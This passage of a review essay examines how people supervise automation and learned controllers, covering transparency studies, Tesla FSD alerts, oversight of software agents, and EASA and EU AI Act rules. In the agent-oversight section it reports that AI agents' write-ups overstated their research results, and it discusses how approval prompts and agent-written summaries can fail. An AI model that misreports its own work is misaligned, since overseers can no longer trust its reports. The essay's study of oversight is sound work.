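By contrast, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The average effect could still be positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

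The choice of outcome could easily produce this disagreement. Rajabiyazdi's analysis covered only task performance, whereas van de Merwe's review also covered awareness and workload. A reviewer would count the 2024 study as a success on overall accuracy, speed or workload, but as a failure on how often people caught bad advice. The navigator study supports transparency on awareness but counts against it on the time people need to understand a decision.

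The benefit a review finds also depends on which studies it includes. A review of studies in which people judge recommendations will probably find a larger benefit than one that includes agents like the procedure automation in the nuclear simulator. Studies also differ in what they compare. Researchers who add predictions to a display that already gives the automation's plans and reasons are testing a smaller change than those who start with a display that gives almost no information. Skraaning and colleagues complain that tests of the three-level model often lack a basic display for comparison.

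The result can also depend on the method of averaging. Imagine ten equally precise studies with an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.2. If they all measure the same true effect, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.42, a clear benefit. If the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for the average runs from about −0.03 to 0.63, so the same average is no longer statistically significant.

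The second calculation is more realistic because transparency experiments use such different tasks and displays. Those differences also make the average less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether transparency helps with a particular job. The evidence is fairly good for people judging one recommendation at a time, but much weaker for people supervising an agent that carries out a long series of actions.

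The sceptical findings come from closely connected researchers, since Rajabiyazdi worked with Skraaning and Jamieson. Many of the favourable findings come from people who designed the displays they tested. Both sets of findings may still be right, but independent groups should repeat the work, especially with agents.

### The US Army's test of 24 aviators

The American study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that transparency does harm. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. The automation could take over one of the jobs when a computer model estimated that an aviator's workload was too high.

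In half the runs, an extra panel showed aviators the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in or hand a job back. It also let them adjust how the automation made decisions. In the other runs, they had only a row of switches. With either display, the automation either took over by itself or suggested a change by colouring a switch and left the decision to the aviator. Each aviator spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations.

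Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend hiding such information by default in demanding flight. But the averages in their results mostly show the opposite. The table combines runs where the automation took over with runs where it only made suggestions.

| Measure | Without panel | With panel | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
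| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |

The contradiction over workload seems to involve a minus sign. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a higher number meant a higher workload. Multitasking efficiency therefore appears as about −0.63 without the panel and −0.80 with it. On that scale the panel reduced workload, but they describe the change as an increase. Their conclusion that aviators were better at foreseeing events without the panel also conflicts with the averages.

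The study gives little support to the advice to hide the panel, unless the published averages are wrong. Aviators did understand the situation less well with the panel, perhaps because they spent time reading about the automation instead of doing the four jobs. The panel also gave them extra control, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the information.

Letting aviators decide whether to switch the automation on had a clearer effect. They scored 0.84 for understanding when they decided and 0.64 when the automation took over by itself. Their radio scores were also higher when they decided, at 69 compared with 44. This fits Endsley and Kiris's view that people understand a task better when they play an active part in it. However, one of the questions asked which jobs had been automated, and people are more likely to remember a switch they pressed themselves.

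### When an explanation replaces checking

The more serious risk may be that a good explanation makes people stop checking the automation. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with a more transparent display checked the automation less and decided faster, but their decisions were no more accurate. Saving time without losing accuracy is useful in an office, but a safety supervisor benefits from checking less only if the automation's mistakes remain easy to see.

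Chen and colleagues' research shows why trust is a poor measure of success. In one of their experiments, participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. When the display added predictions to the robot's plans and reasons, people understood the robot better and trusted it more, without a higher workload. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. More trust is appropriate if the robot is reliable, but an equally persuasive display could raise trust in an unreliable one.

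Designers could reduce clutter by showing explanations only when operators ask for them, as Jose and colleagues suggest for ships. But Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. Operators also have no reason to ask for an explanation if they don't suspect a mistake.

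Some automation needs very little explanation, but designers can safely hide how a system works only if the operator never has to correct it. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. A driver can't usefully review the system's decisions during a skid, though a light showing that it has stepped in can warn of a slippery road. Boeing treated MCAS in much the same way, but MCAS could fail in a way that required the pilots to act.

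When the operator has to correct the automation, the display should include evidence that doesn't come from the automation's conclusions. On the ship, the display could keep the raw radar picture visible beneath the software's symbols. A supervisor could then notice an echo with no symbol on it, which may be a vessel the software has missed. An explanation of the planned turn wouldn't include that vessel.

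## What changes when the controller is learned

Engineers wrote the rules that MCAS followed, so anyone with the specification could work out when it would move the stabiliser. A learned controller gets its rule for turning sensor readings into actions from training data or from trial and error. Its designers may know how often it succeeds but not why it took a particular action. They can still build displays and controls that report on it, but they first need accurate information about how it chooses its actions.

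### From sensor readings to actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes a learned controller small enough to follow step by step. It steers one simulated aircraft across a map 40 nautical miles on each side, with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step it receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. It can turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or hold its heading.

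A neural network computes the choice from the inputs. Each of the 128 units in its first layer multiplies the six inputs by its own six weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. A second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer produces a score for each of the three actions, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. The network has about 17,800 adjustable numbers.

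Each score predicts the total reward that will follow an action. The simulated aircraft loses 200 points for entering the zone and earns up to 200 for reaching the target. During training, called reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, partly at random, and adjusts the weights so that the predictions come closer to the rewards. Nobody writes a rule such as "turn left if the zone is less than eight miles ahead". Other learned controllers imitate recordings of people, but their rule is also a large set of weights.

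### How it differs from an autopilot

When an autopilot is in "open descent", the crew can read the mode's name on a display and look it up in a manual. The no-fly-zone controller has no modes, so pilots would have fewer to learn. But it shifts gradually from avoiding the zone to heading for the target, so there is no moment at which a display could announce the change.

The reasons for a learned controller's actions are also harder to recover. An engineer can trace an autopilot's action to a written condition, whereas thousands of weights contribute to each of the network's decisions. Mehmeti and colleagues use a saliency map, a bar chart of how much a small change in each input would alter the highest score. The bars for the zone's coordinates were tallest when the aircraft was near the zone, which the researchers interpret as the controller prioritizing safety.

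But an input can change the highest score without changing the decision. Suppose the score for turning left is 10d + h and for turning right is 10d − h, where d and h are inputs. The map would show d as ten times as important as h, even though d raises both scores equally and so has no effect on the choice. The zone also stayed in the same place throughout the experiment, so the height of its bars shows how the network would react if the zone moved, which never happened in training.

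Engineers can specify the conditions an autopilot is designed for and make it disconnect when its sensors disagree, although it doesn't usually estimate its own confidence. Nobody can list the conditions a large network has learned to handle, and the network produces an action for any input. Many networks convert their scores for possible actions into percentages that look like confidence. With the usual formula, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If an unfamiliar input makes all the scores five times larger, the first becomes 99 per cent, although the network has no better reason to choose that action.

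An autopilot that is compensating for a fault also tends to leave physical signs. Before the China Airlines 747 rolled over, its control wheel was well off centre because the autopilot was correcting for the engine. A learned driving system that fails to detect a stopped car makes no correction for it, so the steering stays smooth and the speed steady until the driver brakes or the car hits something. An ordinary autopilot can also mask a fault, but a designer can at least display its growing correction.

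### What a learned controller could report

Designers can still choose from several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | How designers produce it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's action, felt at the control | A motor moves the wheel or stick to match each command | A missed obstacle causes no movement, so the wheel feels normal |
| Planned path | The network outputs future positions, or software simulates its next steps | The path can look sensible because the obstacle is missing from the controller's data |
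| Uncertainty | Software compares several networks, or calculates the likely error of one | Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake |
| Distance from familiar conditions | Software compares the current input with the training data | A strange scene may be harmless, and a familiar one may contain a rare hazard |
| Raw sensor view | A screen shows the camera or radar picture without labels | The operator may see a hazard and assume that the controller has detected it |

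Designers might estimate uncertainty by training five networks to estimate the distance to the car ahead and comparing their outputs. If the outputs are 38, 40, 40, 41 and 41 metres, they are probably about right. If they range from 20 to 90 metres, the driver should be ready to brake. But if glare hides the car from the camera, all five networks may make the same mistake and report a clear road.

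Distance from familiar conditions needs a measure of similarity. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for making predictions with error bars, gives more uncertain answers as the input becomes less like the training examples. In a simplified case with a single training example and a small allowance for noise, the uncertainty is

variance = 1.01 − s² / 1.01

where s is the similarity between the new input and the example, from 0 to 1. An identical input gives a variance of 0.02, a half-similar one 0.76 and a completely different one 1.01. The result depends on how the software measures similarity. If it treats a foggy image as much like an empty road, the variance will be low when it should be high.

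### Handing control back when perception is uncertain

Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version of this calculation in *SPIRIT* to decide how much control a robot should have. Their robot arm hangs from a cable on a platform steadied by propellers, and is meant for jobs such as closing valves in refineries. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset and moves the robot arm with a second arm that provides force feedback. A neural network matches the robot's 3D measurements to a stored model of the plant to locate the valve, and the software then produces a force that guides the arm towards it.

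The robot receives a blend of the operator's command and the guiding force:

F = α · F_operator + (1 − α) · F_guidance

Normally α, the operator's share of control, is one half. If the operator pushes forward with 10 N and the guidance pulls left with 4 N, the robot receives 5 N forward and 2 N left. When the uncertainty exceeds a limit taken from tests in normal conditions, α becomes 1 and the robot receives only the operator's 10 N. The operator feels the guidance force disappear, and the headset shows the uncertainty and the current share of control. The operator can also change the share with a foot pedal.

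Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the robot to grasp a valve they couldn't see directly. With plain remote control and a video screen, 13 succeeded, in an average of 160 seconds. With force feedback and the headset but no guidance, 14 succeeded, in 149 seconds. When guidance was added, all 15 succeeded, in 62 seconds and with a lower workload.

The researchers then simulated a failure of the perception network. All 15 participants succeeded with SPIRIT, compared with six using the system that kept the faulty guidance on. To protect the hardware, however, Lee and colleagues imitated the fault's effect in that second system by shaking the guidance ten times a second. A real perception error might pull the arm steadily towards the wrong place, which would be gentler but harder to notice. They also created SPIRIT's fault with the same kind of random noise they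 had used to check its uncertainty estimates, so the experiment doesn't show how often SPIRIT would detect a failure that arose naturally.

The SPIRIT experiment provides better evidence for changing who has control than for telling the operator about the change. Every group that had the automatic switch also had the touch and headset signals, so the experiment can't show how much those signals contributed. Participants found the signals helpful, but rated their ability to predict the robot's behaviour at only 5.2 out of 8 on average. SPIRIT also relies on the operator being able to finish the job by hand. The operator of a hanging robot has time to work out what to do, unlike the driver of a car at motorway speed.

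### Resistance that conveys a robot's intention

Operators may also want to know what goal a learned controller is working towards, even when it has no perception problem. In Chen, Xu and colleagues' *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), people guided a robot arm to one of three pieces of stationery on a desk. The researchers had trained a separate network for each item to imitate human demonstrations of reaching it. The software compared the operator's movements with what each network would do and estimated the probability that the operator wanted each item. Its confidence was the gap between the two highest probabilities, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 gave a confidence of 0.2.

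At low confidence, the robot resisted movement by an amount that depended on direction:

damping = K · (d₁ − d₂ · cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the operator's direction and the robot's intended direction, and d₂ grows with confidence. The study set K at 10 N·s/m and d₁ at 2. When d₂ is 1, the damping is 10 N·s/m if the operator moves the robot in its intended direction, 20 if sideways and 30 if the opposite way. At high confidence, a springlike force pulled the robot towards its goal instead. Operators with a force-feedback device could feel some of these forces in the hand, while those with a game controller had to judge them from how easily the robot moved.

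Twelve people tried three versions: no help, ordinary shared control that blended their commands with the robot's, and shared control with the guidance field. In some trials they had to change their minds partway. Ordinary shared control saved time but did not significantly reduce the disagreement between the person's commands and the robot's. When people went back and forth between items, it led to more disagreement than no help. The guidance field reduced both disagreement and completion time, and ten of the twelve people preferred it.

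Chen and colleagues conclude that the field improved mutual understanding, which is plausible because participants also rated the robot's cues as clearer. But disagreement was measured as the difference in direction between the two sets of commands, and a force that favours the robot's direction could reduce that difference without improving anyone's understanding. The confidence estimate also covers only what the person wants, so the robot could have 95 per cent confidence that the operator wants the stapler and still be about to grasp it badly.

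### Explained agents in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving pilots clearances, or instructions to change heading or height. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, builds agents that recommend clearances. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows written rules, and the other, Falcon, searches for the best combination of plans for all the aircraft. Neither was learned, so the study shows how people use explanations when accurate ones are fairly easy to produce.

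For each aircraft, the display highlighted the others that had affected the agent's decision. This let the controllers find mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because it was flying 12 knots faster than the one in front, but at that speed difference the gap closes by only one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers, who have to keep aircraft 5 miles apart when they are at the same height, considered the risk negligible. Falcon also showed its plan for every aircraft, which the controllers valued but found a lot to interpret.

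The explanations made the controllers' trust depend more on the agent's competence, as a supervisor's trust should. When an agent kept making poor decisions, the controllers became increasingly negative about it even though they could see how it worked. These findings are preliminary and come from people watching a simulation, and Procter and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations led to better interventions.

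The project has also trained an agent by reinforcement learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* considers how a controller might supervise it in a future live trial. One of the agent's two networks recommends clearances, and the other estimates future reward. A sudden drop in that estimate could act as a warning, but it would be hard to interpret because the agent loses reward both when aircraft come too close together and when they leave the planned route. If the penalty is 100 points for a conflict and 10 for a detour, a 10 per cent chance of a conflict lowers the estimate by as much as a certain but harmless detour, though the controller should respond very differently to the two.

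According to the case study, a radar gap or an out-of-date flight plan could also make the recommendations unreliable with no obvious sign to the agent or the controller. A designer could show the age and completeness of the data without having to interpret the network.

### Feedback for the people who train robots

People who demonstrate a task for a robot need feedback too, because the robot learns from whatever they do. *HapticWorld* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a learned simulator, which predicts the next camera image and the torque on each of the robot's joints, then passes the predicted torque to the demonstrator's hand.

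The researchers collected demonstrations of opening a microwave, wiping a whiteboard and tipping a box upright against a support. In one condition the demonstrator felt the torque, and in another the simulator recorded it but left the motors off. They trained robots on 50 demonstrations from each condition and tested them on real objects, with 20 attempts per task.

| Task | Successes, torque felt | Successes, torque not felt |
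|---|---|---|
| Opening the microwave | 19 | 14 |
| Wiping the whiteboard | 19 | 5 |
| Tipping the box | 16 | 6 |
| Total out of 60 | 54 | 25 |

Robots trained on real-world demonstrations succeeded 56 times. Feeling the torque also let people record more demonstrations in half an hour, 67 compared with 43. Without it, they pressed too lightly to finish the task or pushed further into a virtual surface than a real one would have allowed. The difference is much larger than in Kota and colleagues' peg-rolling test, and the comparison is better controlled than most because both sets of recordings included torque data. But Peng and colleagues trained each robot only once, so some of the gap could come from chance in the training or the demonstrations.

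The demonstrators felt forces that the simulator predicted rather than measured forces, so they also felt any errors in its predictions. The force updated only ten times a second, which is too slow to reproduce an impact or a sudden slip but was evidently good enough for slow, steady pressing. Operators who have to judge whether a real robot is failing may need more accurate feedback, because they need to avoid acting on a force that the software got wrong.

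### Drivers who supervise learned driving systems

Far more people supervise learned controllers in cars than in laboratories. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) uses neural networks to drive from camera images, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) predicted that several other carmakers would introduce similar supervised systems during 2026 and 2027.

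These drivers have the monitoring job that Bainbridge considered close to hopeless. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites research showing that drivers pay less attention to the road even with simpler assistance systems, and notes that attention varies greatly between people. An extreme case may have occurred in October 2026, when a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that it was active.

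The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined the alerts FSD gives drivers, reviewing nine crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres every second, so an alert one second before impact is of little use. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

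FSD has software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough. These findings suggest that this software can fail in the same conditions as the driving system, because both depend on the cameras. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens per mile, particularly as NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. But it happens, so a driver can't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the cameras are working.

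In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain a 2024 change to its "FSD Degraded" alert, which had gone from red to yellow and lost its chime (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). An alert without a chime may annoy drivers less often, but they have to be looking at the screen to notice it. In Sklar and Sarter's simulator, pilots with only a visual signal missed about one mode change in six. NHTSA also asked how FSD keeps drivers engaged when it isn't alerting them, and what implicit feedback it provides. The steering wheel turns with the front wheels, for instance, but a driver whose hands are off the wheel doesn't feel it move.

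Tesla has since changed the display. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for a version that began to reach some owners in November. Instead of passing on the camera picture, a generative model continuously creates images of the car's surroundings from above and shows FSD's planned actions. Drivers may well find a realistic scene easier to follow than symbols. But a generated picture can look realistic and still be wrong. If the model misses a pedestrian, the driver may see a convincing stretch of empty road. The same update made driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles.

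A warning also has to lead to a good takeover, and a faster reaction helps little if the driver takes the wheel before understanding what is wrong. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which warnings that combined sight, sound and touch produced better takeovers than warnings that used only one of them. Vibrating seats made drivers react faster, but could also make their steering less stable.

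Wang and colleagues' own experiment tested a vibrating vest. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three others converged on it. The position of a buzz on the wearer's back stood for the direction each one was coming from, even if that was straight ahead. For drones, a buzz on the chest or abdomen also signalled that one was approaching from above or below. Their ratings of their own awareness were higher with the vest, without a significant change in workload:

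| Feedback | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

People who wore the vest with the screens switched off felt more aware than people who could see the traffic. The vest may have presented the hazards more clearly, or people may have been unable to tell what they were missing. The simulation always gave the vest the correct positions. In a real car, the vest would depend on the same kind of perception that failed in NHTSA's cases, and a driver who relied on it might not look around when it stayed still.

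Drivers can also override the automation without meaning to. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Tesla's Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house and killed a woman. The finding points to the driver's input as the immediate problem and is not evidence that Autopilot accelerated the car. It shows that investigators need a record of what both the person and the machine did. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in the federal crash records limit what the public can learn from them.

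### People who supervise software agents

A software agent receives a screenshot or text from a program, chooses a click, keystroke or command, receives the result and chooses again. Nearly all current agents rely on large language models, so they are learned controllers too. Their supervisors can't hear an engine or feel a steering wheel, but the agents act in separate steps that software can record, delay or block, and many of their mistakes can be undone.

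The most complete feedback is the raw record of every action and its result. If software outside the agent writes the record, it is also the form of feedback that the agent is least able to get wrong. But an agent can easily take 600 actions in an afternoon, and a person who spent ten seconds reading each one would need 100 minutes. The supervisor would also have to recognise the one command that mattered. The nuclear operators who got no clear benefit from displays of an automated procedure had a similar problem on a smaller scale.

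*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found the usual step-by-step record cumbersome to check. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident in their judgements, but it did not make those judgements meaningfully more accurate, which measuring only speed and confidence would not have revealed.

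Most people who oversee an agent read its own summary of its work. A summary takes a minute to read and can explain the purpose of hundreds of steps, but the model writes it, so it isn't a measurement of what happened. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training AI models that would match a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but their write-ups overstated the results. The experiment covered one difficult task, so it doesn't show how often summaries of routine work are wrong.

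An agent's summary can have the same weakness as the valve light at Three Mile Island. The agent may write "backup completed" because it ran the backup command, whether or not the backup worked. To check, the supervisor needs the size and date of the backup file, preferably from the storage system itself.

An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action until the supervisor allows it to proceed. Unlike a summary, the prompt arrives in time for the supervisor to prevent harm. But suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one is dangerous. Reading each for 20 seconds would take more than an hour, and a supervisor who approved them all without reading would still be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Each harmless request makes reading the next one seem less worthwhile.

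Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve 93 per cent if that many of the requests were sound, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers would have to plant some harmful requests and count how many of those users refuse.

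*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each of an agent's steps to watching it and stepping in. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Watching could be a better use of their attention, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments or how many mistakes they miss.

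Supervisors can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people too readily trusted plans that merely looked plausible.

The wording of a prompt also affects whether the supervisor can spot a harmful action. "Allow the agent to run cleanup.sh?" looks the same whether the script deletes temporary files or the only copy of the accounts, so it breaks the rule for filtering. "Permanently delete 3,214 files from Accounts?" gives the supervisor a reason to refuse. Software can often determine the number of files and whether a copy exists without asking the agent. Designers could then use prompts only for actions that are hard to reverse,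 and link each claim in the summary to the part of the record that supports it.

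## Whether learned controllers should have to provide comparable feedback

The companies that make learned controllers mostly decide what the operator sees, hears and feels. Tesla could take the chime out of an FSD alert, and the maker of a software agent can word an approval prompt however it likes. A law could instead require feedback comparable to that of a conventional machine. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on what "comparable" means.

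### Three meanings of "comparable"

In the strictest sense, comparable feedback means the same physical signal. A learned steering system would have to turn the wheel in the driver's hands whenever it turned the front wheels, and pass on the road's vibration as a steering shaft does. An inspector could check this with a few instruments. But this requirement would hold learned controllers to a higher standard than many machines that regulators have already approved. The two pilots' sidesticks in an Airbus don't move together, and surgeons used the da Vinci surgical robot for about two decades without force feedback.

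More loosely, comparable feedback could mean the same information in any form. The designer could replace the moving wheel with a line on a screen that shows the steering angle. However, the form affects whether people notice the information. Pilots in Sklar and Sarter's study noticed more mode changes when a buzz on the wrist signaled them than when only the display did. Some information also has no equivalent in a learned controller, since a network without modes has no mode name to display.

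"Comparable" could also mean that the operator is just as able to notice and correct a fault. The signal could then be a force, a sound or a picture, as long as the operator catches as many faults as with the conventional machine, and in time to correct them. A designer could also achieve this by changing the machine instead of the feedback, as Boeing did when it limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. This meaning is the closest to what people want from feedback, but it is the hardest to check because it requires testing operators as well as equipment.

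### What cockpit rules already require

CS 25.1302, a European certification specification for large aeroplanes, requires the cockpit equipment that pilots use to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. It also requires designs that help manage errors, on the assumption that crews will make them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes accompanying guidance on controls, presenting information by sight, touch or sound, and when to show what a system is doing.

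The rule doesn't prescribe particular signals, so a manufacturer can choose linked or passive sticks. It also makes no exception for trained software, so a learned autopilot would have to behave predictably too. That is a demanding standard for a network whose designers can't fully explain its outputs.

Air traffic control has no equivalent. EU rules require organisations to assess the safety of changes to their equipment, including the effect on the people who use it, but they contain no human factors requirements for the design of that equipment. EASA therefore has no existing design rule for air traffic control to which it could add requirements for AI.

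### How EASA's guidance grows with the AI's authority

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of a concept paper setting out what it expects from machine learning. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper sorts systems into levels by how much authority the AI has, and the need for explanation changes with the level.

| Level | Example | Explanation the user needs |
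|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that detects nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit rules |
| 1B | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what the AI has decided or done |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and work towards a shared goal |
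| 3A | Drones that one person on the ground oversees | Enough to override the AI when necessary |
| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

Under EASA's objectives for these explanations, the company seeking approval works out which outputs need explaining (EXP-10). The explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and let the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12). They might cover the AI's goal, its data sources and the weight it gave to each factor. The company should also set the amount of detail (EXP-13), which users can adjust if the system allows customisation (EXP-14). EXP-15 covers timing, and EXP-16 covers further detail on request.

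The timing advice is sensible. If an AI can lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision during a time-critical situation, so the explanation can come later. This fits the evidence that displaying reasons can slow people down.

EASA's advice on how much detail to give is riskier. Under EXP-13, the company considers the user's general trust in the system, and EASA suggests that a user who trusts it may accept a shorter explanation. But an operator who trusts a system too much is the most likely to miss its mistakes, and a shorter explanation would give that operator less evidence of them.

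Two further objectives may matter more for safety. Under EXP-17, the company should ensure that explanations are valid. This is difficult for a learned controller because a chart of which inputs mattered can look convincing and be wrong. The concept paper suggests no method for demonstrating validity. Under EXP-19, the user should get information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct the problem, which comes close to requiring the same ability to intervene. FSD would not have met EXP-19 in the crashes where the driver got no alert until immediately before impact.

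At Level 3B, the user no longer needs explanations, but investigators still have to find out why an aircraft crashed, so EASA has a separate objective for recording the AI's inputs and actions. Level 3A seems the most difficult for feedback, because the person on the ground isn't watching all the time but has to understand the situation quickly enough to overrule the AI. This is the takeover problem Bainbridge described.

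### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists or works with people (Levels 1 and 2) and was trained through supervised or unsupervised learning. That leaves out controllers trained through reinforcement learning (trial and error), such as the air traffic agents.

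In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a blog post summarising the draft's opening chapters, describes two substitutes for constant supervision: "remote oversight", in which a person steps in only after an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate automatic system does the monitoring.

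A person who waits for an alert can't catch a fault that goes undetected. An automatic overseer could do better, but only if it has its own sensors or at least its own way of interpreting the controller's sensor data. FSD's visibility check shows the risk of sharing sensors, since it relies on the same cameras as the driving system.

The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August 2026. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed the draft as a proposed issue. The paper also advised regulators to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, because putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough. The binding rules were further behind. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework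 to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace had reported that it was due in 2026.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers many industries and sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

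- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring the same ability to intervene, but it doesn't specify how many faults the overseer should catch, or how quickly. The maker can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place, or do both. A company could therefore try to meet part of the duty with procedures when the operator needs a better alarm. The requirement for a safe stop also suits an industrial robot, which can usually stop where it is, better than an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

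The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out the companion duty on transparency. The system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions that describe its accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The instructions must describe any technical means of explaining the output "where applicable", which is weaker than requiring the system to have such means. Instructions also mostly help before a fault, since someone who has read that cameras perform poorly in glare still needs to know when glare is obscuring a particular camera's view.

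These duties were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later.

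### How far the Act reaches aircraft and cars

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to most AI in aircraft and cars. The laws on vehicle approval and aviation safety are in Section B of Annex I. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which reproduces the amended text, only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. Instead, the Act amends the sector laws so that future rules made under them must take its high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is the first attempt to do this in aviation.

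*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives August 2028 as the start date for high-risk duties on vehicle safety components. A carmaker's duties will depend on the vehicle rules, so the date would be misleading if it suggested that a lane-keeping system must meet Article 14 that day. The steering regulations so far concentrate on faults and warnings.

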